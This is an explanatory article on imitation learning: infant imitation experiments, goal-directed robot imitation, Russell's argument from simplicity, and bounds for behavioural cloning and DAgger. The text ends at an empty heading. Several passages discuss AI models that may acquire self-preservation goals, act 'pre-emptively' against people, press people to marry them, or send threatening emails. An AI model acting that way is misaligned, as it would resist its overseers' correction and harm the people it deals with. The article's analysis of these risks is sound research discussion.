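# Imitation learning and the goals a learner may acquire from human demonstrations

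## Copying an action and adopting its aim

Imitation learning trains a machine to do a task from records of people doing it, rather than from rules a programmer writes or from the machine's own trial and error. It suits tasks, such as soccer, that people can do more easily than they can explain. Suppose a robot watches recordings of thousands of human matches and learns to do what a player would do next at each moment of play. After enough training it dribbles, passes, shoots and occasionally scores. It may have learned only to move its legs in certain ways when the ball and the other players are in certain positions. It may have learned to predict what soccer players do, roughly as a weather model predicts rain, with its motors carrying out the prediction. Or it may have come to want the ball in the net.

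In ordinary play, all three answers fit the imaginary robot's behavior equally well. The difference shows when somebody interferes. Moving the goalposts will stop a robot that has only a repertoire of kicks, but a robot that has the goal of getting the ball into the net will follow them.

A *demonstration* is a recorded sequence of situations and the actions that a *demonstrator*, a person or another system, took in them. It is written s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂ and so on. In football, s₁ might be the positions of the ball and the players at one instant, and a₁ a pass to the left. The *imitator* is the system trained to act as the demonstrator would. Training produces a *policy*, a rule that gives an action, or the probabilities of actions, for each situation. The policy is usually written π(a | s), the probability of action a in situation s. A *reward function* scores situations or actions, and people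 use it to state a goal numerically, such as one point when the ball crosses the line and zero otherwise. An observer can write a reward function that fits the imitator's behaviour even if nothing inside the imitator corresponds to it.

Here, a *goal* is an outcome that a system brings about by changing its means when circumstances change. Whether a system has a goal therefore depends on what it does across many circumstances. A system can have a goal without feeling desire.

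### What "it acquired the goal" may mean

Saying that the robot acquired the players' goal could mean that it *represents* the goal. In this sense, the robot has information about what the players are trying to achieve and uses it to predict what they will do. It can do this while being indifferent to the goal or even opposed to it. A goalkeeper, for example, knows that the striker is trying to score and tries to prevent it.

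The claim may instead be that the robot acts *as if* it had the goal in situations like those in the recordings. This is a weak claim, because an enormous table that paired situations with kicks would also satisfy it, as long as later matches resembled the ones in the table.

The most demanding claim is that the robot pursues the outcome *by new means in unfamiliar situations*. Suppose the net is twenty metres further left, or one of the robot's knees locks, or the ball is half flat. If the robot turns, hops, or passes to a teammate it would normally ignore, and the ball still tends to end up in the net, then the movements have changed but the outcome has not, as the definition of a goal requires. One such success is weak evidence, since the robot may simply have learned to kick towards white posts wherever they stand. Success against a dozen unrelated obstacles is much harder to explain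 in this way.

This test can fail to distinguish a machine that pursues a goal from one that predicts players very well. Players adapt to a flat ball, so a machine that accurately predicts them will adapt too, and in conditions people can cope with, its play will look just like the pursuit of a goal. A better test uses a situation where doing what a player would do differs from doing what gets the ball in the net. For example, human players tire and run less in the last ten minutes. A robot with full batteries that also slows down then is copying players, while one that keeps sprinting is guided by something besides the players' behaviour.

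In the first stage of its training, a language model learns to predict mostly human-written text, whose writers had goals such as a sale, an apology or their own survival. The model may learn only the wording, or it may learn to represent what the writers wanted, or it may adopt some of those goals itself. The last possibility worries the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In November 2026, he warned that systems trained on human data could learn self-preservation, according to Hindustan Times' *Imitation learning could give AI self-preservation instinct* (2026).

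### Infants who finish what an adult could not

Developmental psychologists face the same problem with infants, who readily copy adults but cannot yet explain what they thought the adult was doing. In *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, Meltzoff (1995) avoided relying on speech by having children watch an adult try and fail to do something. A child who copies movements should repeat the failed attempt, while one who has understood the adult's aim should complete the action without ever having seen it done.

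Forty 18-month-old children took part. The laboratory built five objects so that none of the children would have seen them before: a dumbbell that came apart, a box with a recessed button and a stick to press it, a nylon loop and a prong to hang it on, a string of beads and a cylinder, and a plastic square with a hole that fitted over a post. Ten children watched an adult perform each act successfully three times. Ten others watched him try and fail three times, in a different way each time. For example, he brought the stick down to the left of the button, then to the right, then too high, and his hand slipped off one end of the dumbbell, then off the other. He neither frowned nor commented. A third group watched him handle the objects for the same length of time without any apparent purpose, and a fourth saw no demonstration. Every child then had twenty seconds with each object.

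The children who had seen only failures completed an average of 4.0 of the five acts. Those who had seen the adult succeed completed 3.8, which is not significantly different, while the averages were 1.0 after purposeless handling and 1.2 after no demonstration. The children who had seen failures did not reach the result by trial and error. They took 5.1 seconds on average to perform an act, not significantly longer than the 4.0 seconds taken by children who had seen it done. Both groups had real trouble only with the square, because fitting its hole over the post strained their dexterity, so a child could have the aim but lack the skill to achieve it.

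Children of this age can copy pointless movements. Nine of the ten who watched the purposeless handling reproduced at least one of its arbitrary acts, such as sliding the loop along the top of a screen. So the children who watched failed attempts could have copied the misses, but they tried to produce the intended result instead.

However, the children may have worked out the result by extrapolating the movement itself. Meltzoff had two replies. First, the misses fell on different sides of the target and formed no progression towards it. Second, he ran another experiment with sixty children, in which half watched a person's hand slip off the dumbbell and half watched a mechanical device whose pincers gripped, pulled and slipped off in nearly the same way. Both groups watched closely. Afterwards, 60 per cent of those who had seen the person pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 10 per cent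 of those who had seen the machine. But the experiment had no condition in which the machine succeeded, so the children may simply have been less inclined to copy a machine, whatever it did.

These results support the claim about representation best, though even there Meltzoff left open whether the children attributed an intention to the adult's mind or only saw the action as having a goal. His data did not distinguish between the two. The best evidence for the more demanding claim is in a footnote. The dumbbell fitted tightly, and sometimes a child's hands slipped off it, just as the adult's had. The child then immediately pulled harder, and stopped when the toy came apart. This looks like a goal in the full sense, because the child adjusted its effort until it got the outcome. But twenty seconds with a toy is not enough to show whether the child wanted the dumbbell apart or wanted to do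 whatever the adult was doing.

### The lamp and the blanket

If infants can separate an aim from the movements that serve it, they might also judge whether the movements are worth copying. György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király tested this in 2002 with 14-month-olds who watched an adult switch on a lamp by touching it with her forehead. Some infants saw her do this with a blanket loosely over her shoulders and her hands free, while others saw her pretend to be cold and hold the blanket around her with both hands. A week later, 69 per cent of the infants who had seen free hands used their own foreheads, compared with 21 per cent of those who had seen occupied hands, according to Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues (2017) in *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*. All the infants also tried the lamp with their hands.

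Gergely and his colleagues called this rational imitation. If an adult uses her head even though her hands are free, she must have some reason, so it is worth trying the same thing. If her hands are busy, she uses her head only because she can't use her hands, and an infant whose hands are free has no need to copy her. A soccer robot with the same ability would keep shooting with its right foot after seeing a player shoot with his left because his right was injured.

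Weighing an adult's reasons is demanding for a 14-month-old, and Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*, proposed a simpler explanation. An adult wrapped to the neck in a blanket is a strange sight, and infants who stare at the blanket may take in less of what she does with her head. The researchers first replicated the original result, with 10 of 14 infants copying the head touch when the adult's hands were free and 4 of 14 when they were occupied. Then they had the adult wear the blanket, hands occupied, throughout five minutes of play before the demonstration, so that the infants could get used to it. Her hands were as busy as before, and her reason for using her head was if anything plainer. If infants copy by weighing reasons, few should have copied her, but 11 of 15 did.

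A further condition was less decisive. When the adult's hands were free and two bright red smiley faces were on the table as a distraction, 8 of 15 infants copied the head touch, which does not differ significantly from either of the original groups. The case for distraction therefore depends heavily on the infants who had got used to the blanket. A defender of rational imitation could say that an adult who has spent five minutes kicking a ball without using her hands has started a game of doing without hands, which an infant might reasonably join. But nobody would have predicted the blanket result from that explanation.

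Heimann and colleagues found no gap in their own experiments with 63 children aged roughly 13 to 16 months. The head touch was copied by 12 of the 26 who had seen the adult's hands and 17 of the 37 who had seen her wrapped in the blanket, which is 46 per cent in both cases. However, their adult gave no sign of being cold, so the infants had less evidence of why she used her head. Other laboratories have found the gap, including one whose figures, 65 and 24 per cent, were close to the original ones. Markus Paulus and his colleagues offer a third explanation, that infants steady themselves with their hands on the table when they lean forward and may more easily copy an adult whose posture matches their own.

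The gap appears under some stagings and not others, and the reasoning that Gergely and his co-authors infer from it is one explanation among several, so it does not prove that infants weigh means against ends. The infants' use of their hands is also weak evidence, since 14-month-olds touch most things with their hands. Meltzoff's experiments with failed attempts are firmer evidence. The dispute about the blanket is still useful for thinking about machines, because a learner that copies some actions and ignores others can appear to understand the aim when something else, here a large blue blanket, determined what it noticed.

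### A robot that reaches for the dot

An engineer can specify a robot's aim, unlike an infant's, and observe how it affects the copying. Calinon, Guenter and Billard did this in 2005 in *Goal-Directed Imitation in a Humanoid Robot*, using a task from another experiment with children. An adult reaches for one of two coloured dots on a table, sometimes with the nearer hand and sometimes across the body with the other. Children who copy the reach across the body nearly always touch the correct dot, but they tend to use the nearer hand instead. They do this much less often when there are no dots on the table. They seem to give priority to touching the dot, and to attend to the manner of reaching when there is nothing to touch.

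The robot was a small humanoid facing the demonstrator across the table. Motion sensors on the demonstrator's arms and torso recorded his joint angles, and two webcams tracked his hands and the dots. He performed each reach five times. The robot had to use these recordings to work out which features of the demonstration matter to the task, which roboticists call *what to imitate*, and how a body of different proportions can reproduce them, which they call *how to imitate*.

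For the question of what to imitate, Calinon and colleagues relied on a simple idea: whatever stays the same from one demonstration to the next probably matters, and whatever varies probably does not. The program measured how much each feature varied over the five repetitions and turned the result into a weight, close to 1 for a steady feature and close to 0 for an erratic one. It then scored any possible movement of the robot by how far it departed from the demonstrations. Leaving the weights inside the terms, the total cost was

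J = α₁ J(joint angles) + α₂ J(path of the hand) + α₃ J(position of the hand relative to the dots) + α₄ J(which hand)

where a lower cost means a better imitation and the four α's, which add up to 1, say how much each kind of likeness counts. When the dots were absent, the weights in the third term fell to zero. For the question of how to imitate, the program generated candidate movements for each arm, adjusted them to lower the cost, and had the robot perform the cheapest.

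The weights turned out to be little help. The demonstrator had been so consistent that every feature looked important, with average weights between 0.73 and 1.00. The choice of movement therefore depended on the α's. Calinon and colleagues tried two settings, one with all four equal and one that put the dots first: four sevenths for the hand's position relative to the dots, two sevenths for its path, one seventh for the joint angles, and nothing for the choice of hand. These are the costs when the demonstrator had reached across his body:

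| Robot's movement | Equal priorities, dots present | Equal priorities, no dots | Dots first, dots present | Dots first, no dots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach across the body | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Reach with the nearer hand | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

When its priorities were equal, the robot copied the demonstrator's reach across the body but missed the dot because its arm was too short. When the dots had top priority, it used the nearer hand and touched the dot, and once the dots were gone it reached across its body again. Bekkering and his colleagues had found the same pattern in children.

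By the definition above, the robot in the second setting had a very small goal. Its body prevented it from using the demonstrated means, so it reached the same outcome another way. But the goal did not come from the demonstrations alone. The dots were one steady feature among many in the recordings, and the engineers gave them priority by entering the α values themselves. Calinon and colleagues acknowledged that the order of priority among goals is hard to learn by passive observation, and that a robot would need feedback from its user or explicit teaching to learn it.

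Part of the difficulty lay in the demonstrations. If the demonstrator had touched the same dot with different hands and by different paths, the weights for hand and path would have dropped, and the dot would have stood out without anyone's help. Soccer matches provide this kind of variation, since players get the ball into the net by many routes. But players also wear boots in every match, stop at the whistle and embrace after scoring, and a program that looks only for what stays the same cannot distinguish the players' aim from these other regularities.

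## Why imitating a goal-directed player might produce a goal

Calinon's robot reached for the dot because its engineers had given the dots priority. A learner whose priorities aren't set by an engineer needs another way to distinguish the players' aim from everything else that stays the same from match to match. Stuart Russell thinks ordinary training may provide one, because the aim is part of the simplest explanation of what players do.

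### Russell's argument

Russell (2024), in *AI: What If We Succeed?*, a talk to AI safety researchers, made the argument about large language models, but it applies to any imitator. Spelled out, it has four steps:

1. The demonstrator pursues goals, and those goals help to determine what the demonstrator does.
2. Training favours simple explanations of the recorded behaviour.
3. The simplest explanation of goal-driven behaviour resembles the process that produced it.
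4. So the imitator is likely to end up with something resembling that process, goals included.

Russell supports the two middle steps by appealing to "ordinary Occam's razor". Occam's razor is usually advice to prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Here it has to describe what training does to a network, and that description could be false.

Take a striker who looks at the keeper, judges which shot will beat him, and shoots. Anyone who wanted to reproduce ten thousand of his shots could list them all, or could note that he is trying to score and work out each shot from that. The note is shorter. If training pushes the robot's network towards short accounts, the network should come to hold something like the note, and the note mentions a goal. (Some of what players do serves no such goal, of course. They also kick the ball away in annoyance.)

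As evidence, Russell points out that AI systems have tried to persuade people to marry them, which is a normal goal for a human and a deviant one for a machine. This is weak evidence, because novels and letters are full of proposals, so a system that had learned only the wording would sometimes propose too. Stronger evidence would be a system that was refused and then pursued the same marriage by several unrelated means.

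Russell has stated the conclusion with varying degrees of confidence. In *AI Regulation*, his opening statement to a US Senate hearing in July 2023, he said that language models "probably absorb all-too-human goals". In his *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023) for a Senate forum that December, he added that we cannot determine what the goals are or when they might become active. In the 2024 talk, he called the outcome likely, then treated it as settled in the next sentence. He also went further, saying that the models would pursue the goals for themselves instead of helping people to achieve them. According to Hindustan Times, his November 2026 warning about self-preservation extended to "pre-emptive" action by AI systems against people. The argument shows at most that the outcome is likely, and how likely depends on what "simple" means.

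### Counting the bits

One way to make "simple" precise is *description length*, the number of bits needed to write down a rule in some fixed language, where one bit records the answer to one yes-or-no question. Few rules have short descriptions. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) explains that at most 2ᵏ rules can have descriptions of k bits or fewer. For example, at most about a thousand rules can be described in ten bits or fewer. The simplest form of the *minimum description length* principle is to choose the rule with the shortest description that fits the data.

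Hardly any short rule fits everything a person does, so a usable version also has to charge for exceptions. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, add the two costs together. For an imitator whose policy is π, the cost of describing N recorded choices is

total bits = L(π) + the sum over all N choices of −log₂ π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

where L(π) is the length of the policy's own description and the sum is the cost of correcting its predictions. A confident prediction that turns out right costs almost nothing, while a confident one that turns out wrong costs a lot.

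The following example uses invented figures. A striker has shot at the left or the right corner in N different situations, about equally often at each. The imitator sees the situations and has to reproduce the corners. It could use one of three accounts:

- A table lists the corner for every situation. It costs one bit per situation, or N bits in all.
- The rule "shoot away from the keeper" costs 40 bits to state and is wrong 5 per cent of the time. Correcting it costs −0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95, or about 0.286 bits per situation.
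- A goal, "the ball in the net", comes with a planner, a procedure that works out what each shot would lead to and picks the one that best serves the goal. Together they cost 500 bits and make no errors.

| Situations (N) | Table of shots | "Away from the keeper" | Goal plus planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 43 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 326 | 500 |
| 1,600 | 1,600 | 498 | 500 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 2,904 | 500 |

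The table gives the shortest description for up to about 56 situations. The rule is then shortest until N is near 1,600, when the bits added by its errors equal the planner's extra 460 bits. Beyond that, the planner is shortest, by a margin that grows with N. A learner that prefers short descriptions should therefore memorise the shots if it sees only a few, learn a rule of thumb from a season of them, and find the goal only after a career's worth.

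The example favors the planner because it compares it with only two alternatives. Suppose another 60 bits of qualifications, such as ones about defenders on the line, cut the rule's errors to 1 per cent. The improved rule would take 100 bits plus about 0.081 bits per situation, or 229 bits at N = 1,600, which is less than half the planner's total. The planner would not take fewer bits than this rule until nearly 5,000 situations. If 300 bits of qualifications removed every error, the planner would never take fewer bits.

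The planner in this example also makes no errors, because the striker makes none. A real striker favours one foot and misjudges distances. If he sometimes chooses at random, that does little harm to the argument, since no description can predict those shots and every description needs roughly the same extra length to record them. But the description would have to include his regular weaknesses. The shortest one might then consist of a goal, a planner and a list of those weaknesses, and an imitator that learned it would play like him rather than like an ideal player with the same goal.

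### What would make the planner cheap

Variety in the recordings matters more than their number. If every shot comes from a training session where the keeper stays at the left post, the rule never errs, and a million more shots of the same kind will not justify the planner's 500 bits. Unusual situations expose the rule's mistakes. Marty and colleagues similarly conclude from their formula that a learner needs less data to abandon a simple but unreliable cue when its training environments are more diverse, because the cue makes more mistakes in them.

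The network also has to be able to implement a planner. Looking several passes ahead takes many steps, and an ordinary network has a fixed number of layers to do them in. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) reviews results showing that networks of bounded depth or memory cannot compute everything a general-purpose computer can. Networks can do so if they run the same layers repeatedly with enough memory, or if they write out intermediate steps and read them back, as language models do when they reason in text. A robot that has to kick within a fifth of a second may have no time for either, so its network may have to rely on a large set of rules, however many matches it is trained on.

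The strongest point in the argument's favour may be that one planner can be reused for many decisions. Suppose that 480 of the 500 bits describe the planner and only 20 the goal, and that the robot has to learn ten different decisions, such as where to pass and when to tackle. Ten separate rules take 400 bits, plus the bits needed to correct their errors, while one planner with ten goals takes 680. Avoiding the rules' errors now has to save only 280 bits to make up the difference, which takes about 980 situations altogether, or 98 for each decision instead of 1,600.

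By this reasoning, a language model is a better candidate than the robot, because its training text comes from people who planned toward many different goals. Marty and colleagues also suggest that pretraining makes complicated solutions easier to reach later, since the network has already learned some of the structure they require, though their experiments did not test this. But if each additional goal takes only a few more bits to encode, there is little reason to expect a network to settle on one. A language model might have many goals and switch between them depending on the text it is given.

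### Whether training favours short descriptions

Neural networks can learn the table. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) recounts a well-known experiment in which researchers replaced the labels on a set of images with random ones, and standard networks learned them almost perfectly. When trained on the real labels, the same networks also did well on new images. They could have memorised those labels too, so something must have inclined them towards a pattern.

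Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, measured the preference for simple functions in networks small enough to examine thoroughly. The networks computed functions with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. There are 128 possible inputs and therefore 2¹²⁸ possible functions, nearly all of them without any pattern. The researchers set a network's weights at random a hundred million times and recorded which function it computed each time. They measured a function's complexity by how short a standard compression method could make its list of 128 outputs. With each extra bit of complexity, the probability of a given function roughly halved while the number of functions roughly doubled, so the preference for simple functions was just strong enough to offset the greater number of complex ones.

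Mingard and colleagues then trained networks on 64 of the inputs and tested them on the other 64. A learner that picked at random among the 2⁶⁴ functions consistent with the training data would do no better than chance, but the networks did much better when the function they were learning was simple. To check that the preference for simplicity was responsible, the researchers weakened it by drawing the initial weights from a wider range, and the networks then did significantly worse on simple functions. A similar pattern appeared with two standard image datasets.

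This supports Russell's claim that training favours simplicity, but it also works against his conclusion, because the networks with the strongest preference for simplicity most often settled on a function simpler than the one that produced the data. An imitator with the same preference might learn only to "shoot away from the keeper" when the striker was doing something cleverer. Mingard and colleagues also think that much of the success of large models such as GPT-4 probably comes from other biases, which arise from the way they are trained.

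Marty and colleagues tested the trade-off between rules and errors directly. Their networks had to judge whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. The digit's shape determined the answer, but its colour also matched the answer some of the time, and in other versions a small pattern of pixels at the edge showed which source the image came from. The researchers estimated each clue's description length from how much data a network needed to learn it, then calculated how many images it would take before relying on a different clue gave a shorter total description. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976, though the networks switched gradually, using both clues for a while.

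More data led the networks from colour to shape, as Russell would hope, but it could also lead them from shape to the edge pattern. The pattern took more bits to learn and predicted the answers better, as long as the images came from the same sources. Similarly, a soccer robot with enough recordings might recognise each striker by his run-up and recall his favourite corner. This could predict his shots better than any reasoning about the goal, but it would be useless with a player the robot had never seen. A large collection of matches can therefore lead a learner to rely on the players' individual habits instead of their shared aim.

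Both sets of experiments used small networks and artificial tasks. Musat proved a more general result about *weight decay*, a common technique that pulls a network's weights towards zero during training. For networks that can run their layers repeatedly and store each weight with fixed precision, the smallest total size of the weights needed to compute a function grows in proportion to K/log₂ K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for that function. Keeping the weights small therefore amounts to looking for a short program. But the result concerns the best possible setting of the weights, which ordinary training may not find. Musat's preliminary work also suggests that the usual random distributions of weights do not, as a whole, match an ideal preference for short programs.

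Sterkenburg and colleagues object, more fundamentally, that description length depends on the language of description. In a language with a ready-made command for "find the action that leads to this outcome", the goal plus planner might take thirty bits. In a language of pixels and joint angles, even "keeper" takes many bits. Nothing in the recordings favours one language over another. A neural network's architecture and earlier training in effect determine its language, and a short description in that language may not be one that Russell or a soccer coach would call simple.

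They also know of no theorem that connects the simplicity of a single model with success on new data. The existing theorems depend on how rich the set of models available to the learner is. In the invented example, if the striker had been tossing a coin, the chance that *any* rule of at most 500 bits would fit 10,000 shots is at most 2⁵⁰⁰ divided by 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is negligible. So a rule that fits reflects a real pattern. But the same calculation works for any other list of 2⁵⁰⁰ rules fixed in advance, however long the rules are. It depends on how few rules there were to choose from, which doesn't show whether the successful rule works the way the striker does.

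Russell could reply that he needs only a tendency towards simple functions, not a theorem. The evidence for that tendency is fairly good, but it is still a conjecture that it would select a goal and a planner, because neither Mingard nor Marty gave a network the chance to learn that combination. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reject a related argument from simplicity.

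### Modelling a goal and having one

Even if the conjecture is right and the robot's network contains the goal and the planner, the network may use them only to predict what a striker would do. Choosing the shot most likely to go in takes the same calculation as predicting which shot a striker who wants to score would take. Copying the process that produced the data would therefore put information about the striker's goal into the network, but would not settle whether the network pursues that goal.

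Description length cannot settle the matter either. If the only output is the next kick, a network that predicts the player's kicks and one that tries to score give the same output in every situation. They are the same function, with the same shortest program, so a preference for simple functions cannot favor one over the other.

An obvious reply is that in a robot, the difference between predicting a striker's actions and wanting to score has no practical effect. The robot's motors carry out whatever its network predicts, so it adapts whenever a striker would and keeps scoring. It can beat a team whether or not it wants to win. The same reply applies to a language model whose text has effects. Russell noted in 2023 that many laboratories were building agents, systems that plan and act in the world, with language models as components. If such a system predicts that a person in its position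 would send a threatening email, and then sends it, the recipient is threatened whether or not the system had that goal.

This is a good reply, but it fails when copying the striker's behaviour and pursuing the striker's goal would lead the robot to different actions, as happens when players tire and the robot does not. The more the robot's abilities exceed the players', the more often this will happen. Suppose the robot can reliably hit a gap the width of the ball from forty metres. No human player would try that shot, so a robot that only predicts players' actions would pass, while one with the goal of scoring would shoot.

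The reply also fails when the network's output goes to something other than the robot's legs. Engineers could put the same network into a robot goalkeeper, which would use the predicted shot to decide where to dive. The network would be unchanged, but the machine would now work against the goal the network represents. Whether a system has a goal can therefore depend on how it uses its predictions as well as on the contents of the network.

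Differences between the player and the imitator can also appear over a longer period. A striker who keeps missing low shots may spend a month practising them, while a robot whose network no longer changes can only keep predicting kicks. In the online discussion of *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, one participant grants that language models draw on deep knowledge while they produce text, but says that they lack any counterpart to the open-ended learning people do over long periods. Another replies that this makes language models bad imitations of people but is not an objection to imitation learning itself. A perfect imitator of the striker would also practise and get better. To learn that from demonstrations, though, it would need recordings of his months of practice as well as his matches, and some way of changing its own play as he changed his.

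## Training a learner to copy actions

Most robots learn from a fixed set of recordings, and few keep practising after training. The usual method is *behavioural cloning*, in which the learner predicts the demonstrator's action from the situation.

Cloning has three steps. Engineers first cut the recordings into pairs, each consisting of a situation and the action the player took in it. At ten decisions a second, one player's ninety minutes yield 54,000 pairs. Next, they adjust a network's weights so that it gives the recorded actions as high a probability as possible:

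choose π to maximise the sum over all recorded pairs of log π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

Finally, they let the network control the robot. The network receives a situation, produces an action, receives the resulting situation, and repeats this until the whistle blows.

Apart from its sign, this sum is the correction cost from the description-length formula. No term in it measures an outcome. Every recorded action counts equally, whether it is a shot that scores, a shot that misses or a player pulling up a sock. A language model in pretraining maximises the same sum, with the text so far as the situation and the next word, or piece of a word, as the action. A letter asking for money therefore counts the same whether or not it raised any.

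Outcomes can still affect training through the choice of recordings. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, assume that the demonstrations succeed, though not necessarily in the best possible way. A robot trained only on moves that ended in goals would probably score more often than one trained on everything. But the selection only changes which actions the robot copies, and the remaining pairs don't include the reason the engineers kept them.

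### From one slip to the next

A cloned policy's predictions become actions, which determine the situations it faces next. Suppose the robot passes half a metre behind a teammate. The teammate stops, a defender closes in, and the robot faces an arrangement of players that hardly occurs in the recordings, because professionals seldom pass like that. Its next prediction is likely to be worse, and to lead to a situation even less like those in the recordings. Researchers call this *compounding error*, a distribution shift that the learner itself causes.

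Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell proved a limit on the damage, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, took as their starting point. Let T be the number of decisions in a match, each of which can cost at most 1. Let ε be the average probability that the learner departs from the demonstrator's choice in situations the demonstrator reached. If J is the expected total cost, then

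J(learner) ≤ J(demonstrator) + T²ε

With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the learner makes an average of only 0.1 mistakes over the situations the demonstrator faces in a match, yet the bound on its extra cost is 10. In the worst case, all the risk falls on the first decision, where the learner has a one in ten chance of making a mistake. If it never recovers, all hundred decisions cost 1 each, so the expected extra cost is 0.1 × 100 = 10. If the risk were spread evenly, a typical mistake would come halfway through the match and the extra cost would be about 5. Doubling the length of the match quadruples the worst case to 40.

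One T in the formula is the number of chances to make a mistake, and the other is the number of decisions that a mistake can spoil. A learner that could recover within a few steps would largely avoid the second factor.

### Asking the demonstrator

An obvious repair is to show the learner what a player would do in the situations the learner gets itself into. Ross and his co-authors' algorithm, DAgger (short for "Dataset Aggregation"), does this in rounds:

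1. Train a policy on the demonstrator's recordings.
2. Let the policy play, perhaps with the demonstrator making some of the decisions, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Have the demonstrator say what he would have done in each of them.
4. Add these pairs to the data, train a new policy on everything collected so far, and return to step 2.
5. After enough rounds, keep the policy that does best in a final check.

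With enough rounds and data, the bound becomes

J(learner) ≤ J(demonstrator) + uTε + O(1)

where O(1) stands for an amount that does not grow with T, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. If u is 1, then uTε is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1, a hundredth of the earlier figure. The comparison flatters DAgger a little. The O(1) term may well exceed 0.1, and ε now measures mistakes in situations that the learner reached, which may be harder to predict than a professional's.

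DAgger's advantage over plain cloning also depends on the game. A good player can usually make up for a misplaced pass in midfield within seconds, so u is small there, but nobody can undo an own goal in the last minute. If u is as large as T, DAgger's bound is no better than plain cloning's. u measures how well the *demonstrator* recovers. DAgger teaches the learner these recoveries one situation at a time, so a robot trained this way could win the ball back after its own bad pass without having the aim that guided the demonstrator's advice.

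DAgger also needs a demonstrator who can answer questions. A coach can review the robot's positions, but the people who wrote a language model's training text cannot say how they would have continued after the model's mistakes. Another language model can take their place. In *on-policy distillation*, a student model generates text, and a teacher model provides the word it would have produced at each point.

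### When cloning avoids the quadratic cost

The T² bound was long the standard argument against plain cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that cloning with the log-probability objective can do much better. Instead of counting wrong decisions, they considered the chance that learner and demonstrator part ways at any point in a match. Until they do, both have been through the same situations, so this chance is the same whichever of them is playing. Multiplying it by R, the largest total reward a match can bring, gives a limit on the loss. For a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same situation, the result is

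lost reward ≤ 8R × ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

with probability at least 1 − δ, where n is the number of recorded matches and |Π| the number of policies the learner chooses among. The length of the match does not appear. If a match earns one point for a win, R is 1 however long it lasts. If every decision can earn a point, R equals T, and the number of recordings needed grows in proportion to T instead of T². The older bound remains true for any given ε. But a longer match also contains more evidence about the demonstrator's policy, so the learner's chance of ever departing from it need not rise.

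This result holds only if the learner can represent the demonstrator's policy exactly and uses much the same rule throughout the match, since otherwise |Π| grows with the match's length. If the demonstrator acts partly at random and every decision matters, the number of recordings needed can again grow as T², and asking the demonstrator questions does not help in general.

Foster and his co-authors tested the prediction on a simulated walking figure and the Atari game Beamrider, and found that the imitators did no worse over longer episodes. When the task was to close brackets in the right order, the imitators did worse on longer sequences, apparently because the expert's policy became more complex. In every task the expert was a neural network and the imitator had the same architecture, so the imitator could represent the expert's policy.

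People who demonstrate a task feel and see things that a robot's sensors miss. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) reports that cloning errors grow strongly with the length of the sequence when the learner cannot see everything the expert can, and suggests that this mismatch is a deeper cause than a shortage of data. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) finds it unlikely that any efficient method can, in the worst case, do much better than an error equal to the mismatch multiplied by the length of the sequence.

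Mistakes in the demonstrations also make long tasks hard to learn by copying. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers an expert who acts at random some fraction of the time, and a learner that must do as well as the expert would without those lapses. If the learner has only recordings, the number of demonstrations it needs grows exponentially with the number of decisions. When one decision in ten is random and a match has a hundred decisions, only about one recording in 38,000 is free of lapses. If the learner can ask the same error-prone expert what to do in situations the learner itself reaches, the number grows only as a power of the number of decisions. In experiments with language models on school mathematics, the paper's version of on-policy distillation also outperformed plain cloning when the teacher was noisy.

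Foster's result applies better to language models than to robots, because a language model can pick exactly the recorded word, while a robot's kick always differs slightly from the recorded one. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that even when a policy and the expert it copies are both smooth and deterministic, the policy's errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task. This can happen even in a system where disturbances die away by themselves.

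Robots trained by behaviour cloning work better than this suggests, partly because engineers use two techniques analysed by Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*. One is *action chunking*, in which the robot predicts a short sequence of actions and carries it out before observing its surroundings again. The other is adding random noise to the expert's movements during demonstrations, so that the recordings show the expert correcting small deviations.

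Chunking is hard to reconcile with the view that a cloned robot steers towards an outcome. Lazzati and colleagues studied chunking on 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each.

The person's next action was easier to predict from an image ten steps old than from the current one. Robots that acted on old images did as well as robots that used action chunks, even though a robot should steer better with current information. Lazzati and colleagues also found that old images reduce compounding error, but a robot that needs them to avoid mistakes is responding poorly to what is happening now.

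Asking the demonstrator may also change what the learner has to know. A player's *value function* gives the total reward he can expect after each possible action. If two passes are equally good, a cloner still has to learn which one the player prefers, while a learner that knows their values can use either. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, present an algorithm that only has to be able to represent the expert's value function, as long as it can question the expert about situations it reaches itself. They also prove that no method can do this from recordings alone without stronger assumptions. A value function is closer to an aim than a list of actions is, so this result suggests that fixed recordings are a poor source of aims, even when a learner can copy actions from them well.

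### The brake light

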